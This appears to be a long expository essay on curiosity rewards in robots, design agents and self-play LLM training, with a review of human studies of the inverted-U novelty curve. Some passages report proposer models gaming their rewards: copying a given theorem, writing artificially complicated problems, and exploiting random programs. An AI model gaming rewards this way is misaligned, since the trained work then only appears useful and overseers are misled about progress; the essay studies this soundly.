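A robot can easily mismeasure its progress if it only compares its recent errors with slightly earlier ones. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a robot that watches a leaf in the wind, which it can hardly predict, and then turns to a white wall. If its errors are 0.50 for the leaf and 0.02 for the wall, it gets a reward of 0.48 for turning its head, more than three times the real progress in the example above, although it has learned nothing. Turning back gives it a reward of -0.48, so it gains nothing overall by alternating.

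The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1991. The agent makes a prediction, sees what happens, updates its predictor, and predicts the same situation again. The reward is the difference between the two prediction errors. Since both errors concern the same situation, the agent no longer earns a reward just because the wall is easier to predict than the leaf.

As Oudeyer and Kaplan write the formula, both errors also concern the same outcome, and this lets noise back in. Suppose an agent predicts a coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, with the value 0.5. The coin shows 1, so the error is 0.5. If the predictor moves a tenth of the way toward the outcome, its new prediction is 0.55 and its error on that toss is 0.45. The agent receives 0.05, yet the next toss is as unpredictable as before. Whenever a predictor moves a fixed fraction *β* toward each outcome,

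r = E − (1 − β)E = βE

which is the plain reward for error multiplied by a constant. (The Spirograph agent's map behaves in the same way, which is why a single update improved its fit to the strangest pattern the most.) The problem shrinks if the predictor learns more slowly as it gains experience, and it disappears on average if the agent tests itself on outcomes from which it has not just learned.

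Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner used such a test in 2007. Their robot sorts similar situations into regions and adjusts the number and boundaries of those regions as it learns. Within each region, it subtracts its average recent prediction error from its average error some time earlier. The leaf and the wall should end up in different regions, and the noise should earn no reward.

It earns zero only on average, though. If single errors on the noise vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and each average covers 25 predictions, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of

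0.3 × √(2/25) = 0.085

Noise will therefore sometimes look as promising as a source the agent is slowly learning to predict. Averaging over 100 predictions reduces this to about 0.04, but the robot then takes longer to detect real progress.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) reports that a robot dog in the 2007 work shifted its learning to increasingly difficult situations. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) explains such sequences by a feedback loop in which progress makes an activity rewarding, the reward keeps the robot practising, and practice brings more progress until the robot can improve no further at that activity. By then, the robot may be able to learn things that were too hard at the start.

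Information gain applies the same idea to an agent that keeps track of probabilities. Oudeyer and Kaplan define it as the fall in entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

r = C (H(before) − H(after))

If a robot's charger is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, the robot's uncertainty is 2 bits. Finding the first room empty reduces the uncertainty to 1.58 bits, a gain of 0.42 bits. Finding the charger there reduces it to zero, a gain of the full 2 bits. The robot's uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is always 1 bit, so it gains nothing from watching the coin.

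Entropy can also rise as an agent learns. An agent that gives rain a probability of 10 percent has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. If it learns that the true figure is 50 percent, its uncertainty rises to 1 bit, and under this formula it receives a reward of −0.53 for a correct discovery. Storck's agent received its reward for the size of the change in its beliefs, so its reward for the same discovery would have been positive. Oudeyer and Kaplan add that information gain is not always practical to compute when the possible events form a continuous range.

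An agent can also be rewarded for getting better at reaching goals, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call competence progress. A robot sets itself a goal, tries to reach it, and measures how far it ended up from the goal. Its reward is the improvement since the last attempt. A robot arm that misses a cup by 10 centimeters and then by 6 receives a reward of 4, while one that misses an out-of-reach cup by 50 centimeters every time receives no reward. This reward can differ a lot from one for progress in prediction, because a robot may predict perfectly that it is about to tip over and still be unable to stop itself.

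Neither kind of progress accounts for harm. Oudeyer and Kaplan define intrinsic motivation so that it depends only on the mathematical structure of what an agent senses, and they exclude measures that presuppose what a sensor channel means. A motive to stay cool would not qualify, because it requires interpreting a sensor value as a temperature. A robot with only intrinsic motivation could therefore learn to predict how fast its motor overheats without having any motive to prevent the overheating.

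### How well novelty stands in for learnability

Saunders and Gero justified the hump of their hedonic function by saying that moderately novel designs offer a good chance of improving the agent's representation. If they were right, the Wundt curve would be a substitute for learning progress that is easier to compute. Wu says that curiosity in machine learning should concentrate on new regularities that the agent can learn and ignore irregular noise, so noise is a good test of whether the substitute works.

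The Spirograph agent has already shown part of the problem, because static with half its pixels on stays at a novelty of 16 however long the map trains. With other kinds of noise, the novelty settles elsewhere. Let each pixel be on with probability *q*. The prototype's value for the pixel settles at *q*, so the squared difference is (1 − q)² when the pixel is on and q² when it is off. On average this comes to

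q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

and the novelty of the whole picture, with its 1,024 pixels, settles near

n = √(1,024 × q(1 − q))

The table applies the illustrative hedonic function from the Spirograph example, with equal maxima for reward and punishment and a peak at 11.

| Share of pixels on | Novelty after long training | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 0.68 |
| 14% | 11.1 | 0.96 |
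| 30% | 14.7 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 16.0 | 0.50 |

Noise with about 14 percent of its pixels on can hold an agent's attention indefinitely if the agent's preferred novelty is 11. The novelty of the frames has a standard deviation of only about 0.4, so the agent hardly ever sees one whose novelty is too low or too high for it. Ten of the twelve agents in the main Digital Clockwork Muse experiment had this preferred novelty.

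Training worsens the problem by making the agent more interested in this noise. When the closest prototype is a single earlier noise frame, a new frame is about 15.7 units away and has an interest of 0.56. As the prototype becomes an average of many frames, the distance drops to 11.1 and the interest rises to 0.96. In contrast, the agent's interest in a real pattern falls as it learns the pattern. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting novelty of 11, interest goes from 0.96 to 0.79 to 0.38 over the first three encounters. Given both, the agent would end up with the noise. An agent that seeks learning progress would end up with the pattern, since its error on the pattern falls by 3.3 units after the first encounter while its error on the noise stays the same.

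This idealized calculation assumes that the pixels vary independently, that the share of active pixels stays constant, and that the map learns slowly enough for its prototypes to settle at the average. With a learning rate of 0.3, the closest prototype keeps shifting toward the latest frames, which puts the noise at a distance of about 12 instead of 11. If several prototypes each match part of the noise, the distance will be somewhat smaller. The Digital Clockwork Muse agents also compared edges, so the 14 percent would have to hold for the edge map. They would encounter such noise only if their image formulas could produce it, and nobody has reported that they did.

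A preference for moderate novelty can also make an agent reject things that are easy to learn. If an agent knows only nearly blank pictures, a completely black one has a novelty of about 32, far into the aversive range of the Wundt curve. But a black picture is about as simple as a picture can be, and with a learning rate of 0.3, three exposures would reduce its novelty to 11.

Merrick and Maher's habituation would at least stop the agent from seeking noise indefinitely. If every frame matches the same prototype, the prototype's novelty declines and the agent stops seeking the noise. But novelty declines just as fast for a pattern that the agent could still learn from.

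The Wundt curve therefore works as a proxy for learnability only where the very novel things are the unlearnable ones and everything learnable is about equally novel to the agent. A designer who controls the environment, as in the Spirograph program, can sometimes arrange this, but a robot's designer usually can't.

### When curiosity should peak in the middle

There is another reason for an agent to ignore what it barely knows, which is that it may never need to know it. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, derive a hump from this idea. They imagine an agent that meets various stimuli and receives a reward whenever it gives the right response. Each stimulus *k* has a need probability *pₖ*, the probability that it will turn up in the future. The agent's confidence *cₖ*, its probability of knowing the right response, grows with the number of exposures *hₖ*, quickly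 at first and then more slowly:

cₖ = 1 − exp(−hₖ)

The value of everything the agent knows is its chance of responding correctly to whatever comes next:

V = Σ pₖ cₖ

Dubey and Griffiths then define curiosity about a stimulus as the rate at which further exposure to it would raise this value. Taking the derivative of *V* with respect to *hₖ* gives

curiosity = pₖ exp(−hₖ)

What happens at high novelty depends on how need relates to past exposure. In a quiz that draws its questions at random from an encyclopedia, a topic that a contestant has never met is as likely to come up as a familiar one. Here *pₖ* is the same for every topic, and curiosity is greatest where exposure is zero. A shop assistant who is learning customers' names is in a different position, because the customers who came often before are likely to come again. If need is proportional to exposure, then

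curiosity ∝ hₖ exp(−hₖ)

and this function has a peak.

| Exposure | Confidence | Curiosity if need is constant | Curiosity if need is proportional to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The peak lies at an exposure of 1 and a confidence of 63 percent. The shop assistant should care most about the customers they half know, because they already know the regulars and a passing stranger probably won't return. Dubey and Griffiths also tested the model with trivia questions. People's choices of which answers to see followed the model in both environments, peaking at moderate confidence in one and at low confidence in the other.

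Most environments probably lie between these two. If need has a fixed part *a* and a part *bhₖ* that grows with exposure *hₖ*, so that *pₖ* = *a* + *bhₖ*, curiosity peaks at an exposure of 1 − *a*/*b*. As *a* grows toward *b*, the peak moves toward complete novelty, and once *a* reaches *b*, curiosity no longer falls at the highest levels of novelty. On this account, a designer needs to know how often new things in an agent's environment come back before fixing the agent's preferred novelty.

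The model explains the hump without appealing to danger or unlearnable stimuli. Every stimulus in the model becomes familiar at the same rate, so none of them is noise. One could add noise by giving each stimulus its own learning rate. Static would have a rate of zero and would therefore arouse no curiosity. The model also treats every correct response as equally valuable. When need depends on exposure, a rare poisonous snake would therefore arouse little curiosity, even though a wrong response to it could kill the agent. Dubey and Griffiths's account of what curiosity is for does not include protection from harm.

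In the proportional case, an agent that has not met anything yet has zero exposure everywhere, so it is curious about nothing. Dubey and Griffiths raise much the same objection to Loewenstein's theory of knowledge gaps. A small fixed term *a* solves the problem by giving a new agent some reason to explore.

### Language models that set their own exercises

Rewards that favor middling difficulty have recently returned in the training of large language models. To improve a model at mathematics or programming, developers give it problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. Good problems are expensive to write, so some researchers have a model write them, and they then need a reward for that model too.

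In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one model as both proposer and solver. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and an output, with one part missing. The solver must predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

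The solver attempts each proposed task several times. If *s* is the share of correct attempts, the proposer receives

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Since no one supplies correct answers, the reward depends on how far the Solver agrees with itself. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the formula as

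r = 1 − 2 |m − ½|

where *m* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The table compares the two rewards for eight attempts, the number that *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) used in a system built on R-Zero's code.

| Share of attempts (s or m) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2/8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
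| 4/8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6/8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only R-Zero's reward peaks at middling difficulty. Zhao and colleagues' reward rises with difficulty up to the hardest task that the solver still occasionally gets right, then drops straight to zero, although they write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most.

In explaining their reward, Zhao and colleagues cite research on task difficulty and on the automatic design of training environments, not Wundt or Berlyne. The abstract of *R-Zero* describes its target as tasks near the edge of the Solver's capability and mentions neither psychologist. Both rewards resemble the Wundt curve in shape, but they depend on how the solver performs rather than on how much a task differs from earlier ones.

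Do tasks that are too hard earn zero or less? In Zhao and colleagues' formula an unsolvable task earns zero, and the penalties of −0.5 and −1 are for wrong answers and malformed responses. *CompassPlay*, a 2026 study that builds on the same training loop, instead describes a fixed penalty for tasks that the solver always or never solves. In practice the difference may be small. Before each update, Zhao and colleagues subtract the average reward for that role and task type and divide by the standard deviation. If proposals earn 0.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reward of zero becomes

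(0 − 0.4) / 0.3 = −1.33

and training makes such proposals less likely. What looks like indifference in the formula works as aversion.

In R-Zero, the Challenger can receive some reward even for a question that baffles the Solver. If the Solver's eight attempts all give different answers, the most common answer still has a share of 1/8, and the Challenger's reward is 0.25. The reward is zero for an easy question on which all eight attempts agree.

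Both systems improved the models they trained. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model, and its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, 1.8 points above the best comparable model that had learned from human-written problems. The gains were 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues report gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base. On their project page, they report a smaller gain in general reasoning, 3.81 points, for the 8-billion-parameter version.

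Absolute Zero relies on separate checks for noise and danger. A program that returns a random bit could keep earning the proposer about 0.5, since a guessing solver is right about half the time and never improves. Zhao and colleagues therefore run every program twice and discard it if the outputs differ, which catches half of the random bits and nearly all random programs with many possible outputs. They also ban software packages that could damage the computer, since a program that deletes files could otherwise earn as much as a harmless one of equal difficulty. The difficulty reward did not keep the solver's reasoning harmless either. The version built on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote disturbing trains of thought, and Zhao and colleagues call for training that takes safety into account.

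### What a middling success rate misses

*CompassPlay* (2026) compares the same system with and without a reward for the proposer, which work on curious agents mostly doesn't do. The solver learned in every case. In the "solver only" run, the changing model still made the proposals, but it got no reward for proposing well.

| Training | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
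| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| With Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| With *CompassPlay*'s reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Most of the improvement came from practice on whatever the model proposed. The difficulty reward added about 2 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. These small differences are uncertain because the solver-only method had one run, while each of the other methods had three.

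*CompassPlay* rewards an estimate of learning progress. For each proposed task, the program computes the direction in which training on it would adjust the model, and compares this with the direction that would improve the model's answers to 32 reference problems in mathematics. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Two tasks with the same success rate can therefore receive different rewards. Each task still has to pass a difficulty test, which requires the solver to succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

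SOAR, another system from 2026, measures learning progress directly. *CompassPlay* describes SOAR as training a copy of the solver on a group of new problems and rewarding the proposer with the copy's gain in accuracy. This is close to what Schmidhuber had in mind, but it takes a lot of computation. In a reconstruction for *CompassPlay*, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 hours of processor time, compared with 95 hours for 200 steps of *CompassPlay*. The reconstruction also ended with lower accuracy, though it was a single run and differed from the original in five ways.

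Other recent work also suggests that rewarding middling difficulty is a poor substitute for rewarding learning progress. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that when problems are rewarded only by success rate, the proposer ends up writing artificially complicated ones that teach the solver little, and improvement levels off. The proposer then resembles the agent that settles on noise at its preferred novelty. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on questions about images, objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A yes-or-no question that the solver answers by guessing earns nearly the maximum reward, even if the solver can never learn the answer.

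Most successors therefore keep middling difficulty as the target and add something to it. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer's target shifts to whatever problems the solver currently finds moderately difficult. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, likewise gives less reward for simple questions as the solver improves. A moving target fits the learning explanation of the hump better than the caution explanation, because a problem becomes attractive once the solver can make progress on it, without any evidence that it is safe.

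These systems make little use of novelty in the sense of distance from earlier inputs, and they set no upper limit on it. R-Zero penalizes questions that resemble others in the same batch too closely, but not questions that differ too much from the rest. *CompassPlay* needed something similar for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The proposer was given a theorem and rewarded for new ones that would train the solver in the same direction. It soon learned to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were nearly identical to the one it was given, and many had changed only the names.

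Multiplying the difficulty reward by the share of wording that was new reduced copying to below half a percent. With this combined reward, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward alone. After 150 rounds, it was only slightly ahead, with 2,031 theorems against 2,010. With novelty alone as the reward, the proposer did not copy either, but the solver proved on average about eight fewer theorems than with the difficulty reward.

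## Whether people show the downward side of the curve

The reward in R-Zero needs no support from psychology, because researchers can test directly whether it improves the trained model. Saunders and Gero, by contrast, borrowed their hedonic function from Berlyne's theory of human pleasure. In experiments, people's responses to increasing novelty have sometimes risen and then fallen, sometimes risen steadily, and occasionally dipped in the middle, depending partly on how the experimenters defined novelty and which response they measured.

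### Infants who look away

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a series of cartoon boxes. Each box opened and closed repeatedly, revealing either a toy or nothing. The probability that the toy appeared was fixed for each box but differed between boxes. The display stopped once the infant had looked away for one second.

To measure how surprising each event was, Kidd and colleagues calculated what an ideal learner would expect after the same events. The learner counts past events and starts with one imaginary event of each kind, so that nothing has a probability of zero. If an event has happened *c* times in *n* openings and *k* kinds of event are possible, then

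p = (c + 1) / (n + k)

surprisal = −log₂ p

If the toy has appeared in all of the first four openings, seeing it again has a probability of 5/6 and a surprisal of 0.26 bits, while an empty box has a probability of 1/6 and a surprisal of 2.58 bits. If the toy has appeared in only two of the four, either event has a surprisal of 1 bit. Infants were most likely to keep watching at about 1.25 bits, or a probability of 42 percent, and looked away more often when the surprisal was lower or higher. A second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each, found the same U-shaped pattern of looking away.

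In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in squared surprisal multiplied the chance of looking away by only 1.05, and the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In the second experiment the factor was 1.31, or 1.43 if the learner also took the preceding toy into account. The curve there was lopsided, because infants looked away more from very predictable events than from very surprising ones. The analysis pooled all the infants without allowing for differences between them.

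Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid spending effort on events they probably can't learn from. Saunders and Gero made a similar argument for their agents. The toys were deliberately neutral, and an empty box is unlikely to frighten an infant.

Some evidence also suggests that the peak moves with experience, as the learning explanation predicts. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports the change its title describes. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* cites earlier studies in which the highest complexity that infants preferred rose with age. In its own experiment, the number of edges in a scene affected looking time among older infants but not among younger infants or toddlers.

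### Curiosity about trivia

Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), gave 19 students at the California Institute of Technology 40 trivia questions while scanning their brains. The students silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and said how confident they were in the guess. Kang and colleagues then expressed each curiosity rating in standard deviations above or below that student's average. With *P* as confidence from 0 to 1, the best-fitting curve was

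curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

The curiosity curve peaks at 0.52 when confidence is 46 percent, and falls to −0.49 at no confidence and −0.88 at full confidence. The negative values mean only that a student was less curious than usual, and don't show aversion. The ratings seem to reflect a real wish to know. In a further experiment with 30 students, higher curiosity made them more willing to spend a token or wait to see an answer.

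Whether curiosity falls at high uncertainty depends on how one measures uncertainty. Kang and colleagues used P(1 − P), where P is a person's confidence that their guess is correct, and in their theory curiosity rises with it. The formula gives zero uncertainty to someone who is sure that their guess is wrong, even if they have no idea what the right answer is. A student with no idea which of 100 countries is correct faces 6.6 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a student torn between two. If the first student is less curious, the result fits a rising line on the P(1 − P) scale and the falling side of a hump on the entropy scale.

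The hump also depends on whether people care about the answer. Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023), in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, analyzed 41 people's responses to 20 of the same questions and another 38 people's responses to questions about COVID-19. Curiosity again peaked at moderate confidence in both groups. But when people considered a question important, their curiosity was also high at low confidence and fell only as confidence rose. One might expect this from Dubey and Griffiths's idea that curiosity depends on need.

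In both groups, importance alone predicted curiosity better than the humped curve did. For the COVID-19 questions, the curve was hardly better than a model with no predictor. It scored 2,140 on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, against 2,142 for the model with no predictor. Spitzer and colleagues treat only differences above 10 as clear.

*The limits of curiosity* separates two kinds of confidence that a single rating can mix together, and curiosity had an inverted-U relationship with neither. Curiosity was high at both low and medium confidence when people judged how well they knew a topic, and it rose steadily with their confidence that their answer was correct.

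Some researchers still treat the hump-shaped curve as established. In *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity*, Buyalskaya and Camerer call it predictable across life stages. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, a reinforcement learning paper, also presents it as a fact about people.

The evidence is more mixed in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), where Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues list experiments in which people's exploration fits a reward for novelty, surprise, information gain or progress. They suggest that the best strategy differs between environments. In their simulations, agents that sought a combination of novelty and information gain always came close to the best performance. The novelty part of this reward, like the counting bonus, does not fall as novelty increases.

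### Beautiful chairs and ugly ones

Design agents judge forms, so studies of taste may be more relevant to them than studies of trivia. In *Effects of Novelty and Its Dimensions on Aesthetic Preference in Product Design* (2012), Hung and Chen asked 60 Taiwanese undergraduates to sort photographs of 88 chairs into nine groups from typical to unique, and again from ugly to beautiful. The students found moderately novel chairs the most beautiful. An inverted U explained 18.3 percent of the variation in beauty, compared with 1 percent for a straight line.

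That leaves most of the variation unexplained. Moderately novel chairs ranged from beautiful to ugly, and highly unique chairs varied too. One that resembled a high-heeled shoe was among the ugly ones, while one without legs was among the beautiful ones. An agent that measured only novelty could not tell these two chairs apart.

Hung and Chen explain the hump without an aversion system. They suppose that people like novelty and also like typicality, and that the two preferences multiply. If novelty *x* runs from 0 to 1 and typicality is 1 − *x*, then

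preference = x(1 − x)

which is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.5. People could therefore rate a very strange chair poorly because it lacks the typicality they like, without finding strangeness unpleasant in itself. Hung and Chen also describe a study by Leder and Carbon in which people at first preferred a classical car interior but came to prefer a more innovative one after seeing the designs repeatedly.

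The shape of the curve varies with the kind of object. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* cites studies in which people preferred moderate complexity in music, drawings of house fronts and random shapes, as well as a 2017 review by Chmiel and Schubert of the inverted U in musical preference. In other studies it cites, appreciation rose steadily with complexity for snowflakes and texture patterns, but followed an upright U for solid objects, with moderately complex ones appreciated least. *Berlyne Revisited* found that even within music, beauty and liking can follow different curves.

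Martindale, Moore and Borkum (1990) ran seven experiments on Berlyne's theory. They tested the inverted U, whether collative properties such as complexity are the most important predictors of preference, and Berlyne's claim that the sources of arousal add up, so that more of one lowers the preferred amount of another. For example, people should prefer a simpler tune when it is played loudly. Hung and Chen count this work among the experiments that failed to confirm Berlyne's hypothesis about complexity. Saunders and Gero tested Martindale's Law of Novelty with agents that used the inverted U, which Martindale's own experiments had not supported.

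Defenders of the hump reply that many studies cover only part of it. People will seem to prefer novelty if all the objects are fairly ordinary, and familiarity if all are strange. Kidd and colleagues make this point about infants, and Hung and Chen about products. Hung and Chen add that a collection can also be too varied, because one person may compare a chair with a stool while another compares it with an armchair. These replies are reasonable, but researchers can use them to explain away almost any result unless they predict in advance where the peak will be.

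Averaging ratings across people can also produce a hump that no individual shows. If one person rates a simple, a moderate and a complex pattern 2, 6 and 7, and another rates them 7, 6 and 2, the averages are 4.5, 6 and 4.5, which peak in the middle although neither person's ratings do. In *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder*, people judged checkerboards scrambled in steps of 10 percent, and most favored either the ordered patterns or the random ones. Hung and Chen averaged the students' ratings before fitting their curve, so they can't rule out this effect. Kang and colleagues looked at individuals and found that three quarters of the students were most curious when their confidence was between 45 and 55 percent.

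### A separate curve for each reader

Abbas and Niu (2019), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, fitted a Wundt curve to each user of a book recommender. Their Amazon data contained about 3.7 million ratings of 494,108 books by 127,627 users, whose histories covered 4.7 years on average.

A book counted as surprising if its topics rarely occur together. For topics *a* and *b*,

surprise = −log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

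where the probabilities come from the number of Wikipedia articles that mention each topic or both. If one topic appears in 1 percent of articles and another in 2 percent, one would expect 0.02 percent to mention both by chance. If only 0.005 percent do, the surprise is 2 bits. The most surprising pair of topics sets the book's score, which shrinks the more the user has read about them.

For each user, Abbas and Niu plotted the surprise scores of the books in that person's history and fitted a smooth curve. They took the curve's peak as the user's preferred level of surprise. On a scale from 0 to 1, five example users had peaks at about 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. An ordinary recommender then proposed 100 books, and the new program reordered them by how close their surprise scores were to that user's peak.

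To test the program, Abbas and Niu held back some books that each user had rated highly and mixed them with the proposals. Reordering moved more of these books toward the top with all three recommenders. However, agreement between the rankings and users' star ratings almost disappeared, with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, falling from between 0.07 and 0.13 to below 0.01. With two of the recommenders, different users' lists also became slightly more alike, even though the system is based on personal taste. Abbas and Niu suspect that a few very popular books caused this.

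These curves show which books people chose but not how much they liked them, since a one-star book counts as much as a five-star one. The falling side may also reflect supply, because the surprise scores of the available books form a bell shape. Suppose a shop stocks 100 predictable books, 800 moderately surprising ones and 100 very surprising ones. A customer who buys 20 at random will on average get 2, 16 and 2, and will seem to prefer moderate surprise. Dividing the number bought in each group by the number in stock would remove this effect.

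The experiment can't show whether one curve would work for everyone, because Abbas and Niu never tested a single curve shared by all users. They did compare surprise scores adjusted for a user's past reading with unadjusted ones, and the adjusted scores placed more of the held-back books near the top. This supports measuring novelty separately for each person, but people might still prefer the same level of it.

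### Looking away, disliking and fearing

The psychologist Joachim Wohlwill showed college students slides of outdoor scenes and modern art that ranged over seven levels of complexity. He counted how often they chose to look briefly at each slide and asked them to rate it. The number of looks rose steadily with complexity, while the ratings peaked in the middle. Both measures used the same slides, so a narrow range of complexity can't explain why only the ratings fell. People will apparently keep looking at things they don't much like, whereas a curious agent usually has a single interest value for both looking and liking.

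| Study | Response | What the lowest response means |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd and colleagues | Looking away | The infant stopped watching, for whatever reason |
| Kang and colleagues | Rated curiosity | Little wish to know the answer |
| Hung and Chen | Rating from ugly to beautiful | Dislike of the chair's appearance |
| Wohlwill | Number of looks | Little exploration |
| Wohlwill | Rating of the slide | Dislike |
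| Abbas and Niu | Books in a user's history | The user rarely chose such books |

Only the ratings of chairs and slides could show something like an interest value below zero, and none of these studies measured fear. Yoon and colleagues did record negative emotions, using three music players they had built to look identical but differ in how easy they were to cope with. People who felt unable to cope were annoyed instead of interested, but a confusing music player poses little threat.

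In an earlier workshop, Yoon and colleagues watched nine design students try out music players. When the students couldn't identify a product, they were interested in it if they were sure it was safe to explore and believed they had the skills to handle it. They were judging safety separately from novelty, which an agent with only a novelty value can't do.

Curiosity can also lead people toward a known danger. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. When people do avoid information, they may do so because of what it could tell them. Spitzer and colleagues mention patients who pass up free HIV tests, and such patients may fear the result even if they know exactly what the test involves. *The demand for and avoidance of information* proposes that people avoid information about questions they don't like thinking about.

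## Whether penalizing high novelty makes an agent cautious

One argument for reading the aversive arm as caution is its similarity to neophobia, animals' wariness of new things. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new*, found that geckos were slow to attack unfamiliar prey, feed near unfamiliar objects and enter an unfamiliar space. If this wariness can protect geckos, a reward that falls at high novelty might do the same for an agent.

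William James explained in 1890 why such wariness helps an animal. A new object may be useful, so the animal should not fear it absolutely. But the object may also be harmful, so the animal should stay alert and learn what it can before settling nearby. James therefore thought the same object could arouse both curiosity and fear. He described sheep and cattle that timidly approach a strange object, turn away in fright and come back.

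Unfamiliarity is also evidence of risk in a more formal sense. Suppose an animal has met a kind of object *k* times without harm and began with no idea of how dangerous it was. By the counting rule that Kidd and colleagues used for their ideal learner, the chance of harm at the next meeting is

1 / (k + 2)

which is 50 percent for something entirely new, 10 percent after eight harmless meetings and 1 percent after 98. The starting figure is far too high for most objects, but with a lower one the estimate would still fall after every harmless meeting.

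### Boredom and anxiety

Wu used a similar pair of motives to classify artificial agents. An agent follows Avoidance of Boredom if it avoids too little stimulation, and Avoidance of Anxiety if it also avoids too much. Wu's table has nine entries for models that follow both rules and six for models that follow only the first. Wu also writes that emotional comfort drives the choice between exploring and avoiding, so a reader might take the nine for cautious agents.

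Only two of these nine entries, those for Saunders and Gero's design agents and Merrick and Maher's game characters, use an explicit Wundt curve. In most of the others, interest falls because the agent has stopped learning or cannot start learning. In one of Schmidhuber's systems, for example, two programs bet against each other on whether a prediction is true, and the winner takes reward from the loser. Each program gains reward from computations that surprise its opponent, until the opponent learns to predict them. Wu's term "anxiety-inducing" here applies to whatever neither program can learn to predict.

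A robot by Uğur and colleagues shows that the second rule is only loosely connected with physical danger. They worried that ordinary reinforcement learning would need so many physical trials that it could damage the robot, so they had it learn only from examples near the boundary between two classes, where it was least sure of the answer. This reduced the number of examples it needed. Although this was a sensible precaution, Wu lists the robot under Avoidance of Boredom alone because its interest has no upper limit.

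Sun and colleagues bring danger into the theory more directly by following Spielberger and Starr, who held that a new stimulus may signal a threat and that enough threat suppresses curiosity. They also give the anxiety system a higher maximum than the reward system, so very intense stimuli always cause aversion. (In Saunders's formula, *Pmax* would be larger than *Rmax*.) However, both systems respond to the same measurement, based on novelty, complexity and the other collative variables. They acknowledge that fear also affects curiosity, but for simplicity they leave it out of their framework, along with hunger and thirst.

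Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (2017), in *A Curiosity Model for Artificial Agents*, likewise write that people are afraid to explore what is completely unknown. They built this idea into virtual ghosts that wander over a tiled floor. A ghost's interest in an object is

interest = G − |n| + S

where *G* is the object's average importance for the ghost's goals and *S* is surprise. The novelty *n* runs from −1 to 1, so its contribution is greatest at 0, apparently the value for something slightly different from what the ghost knows, and equally low at both ends. The only objects on the floor are spheres and cubes, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe no way for either to hurt a ghost.

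### Where unfamiliar things are dangerous

A penalty for novelty is most useful where more novel things cause more harm. For example, a field robot might have to choose between crossing a gravel path, a damp meadow and a bog. On the Spirograph agent's scale, the path has a novelty of 2 and a 1 percent chance of damaging the robot, the meadow 11 and 5 percent, and the bog 25 and 30 percent. With the illustrative curve that falls below zero (*Pmax* = 1.5), the robot's interest in the three is 0.04, 0.96 and −0.50, so it crosses the meadow. Without the aversive arm, the meadow scores 0.98 and the bog 1.00, so it drives into the bog.

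If the robot faces 20 such choices, each among new places with the same novelty and risk, its chance of finishing undamaged is

0.95²⁰ = 36 percent with the aversive arm

0.70²⁰ = 0.08 percent without it

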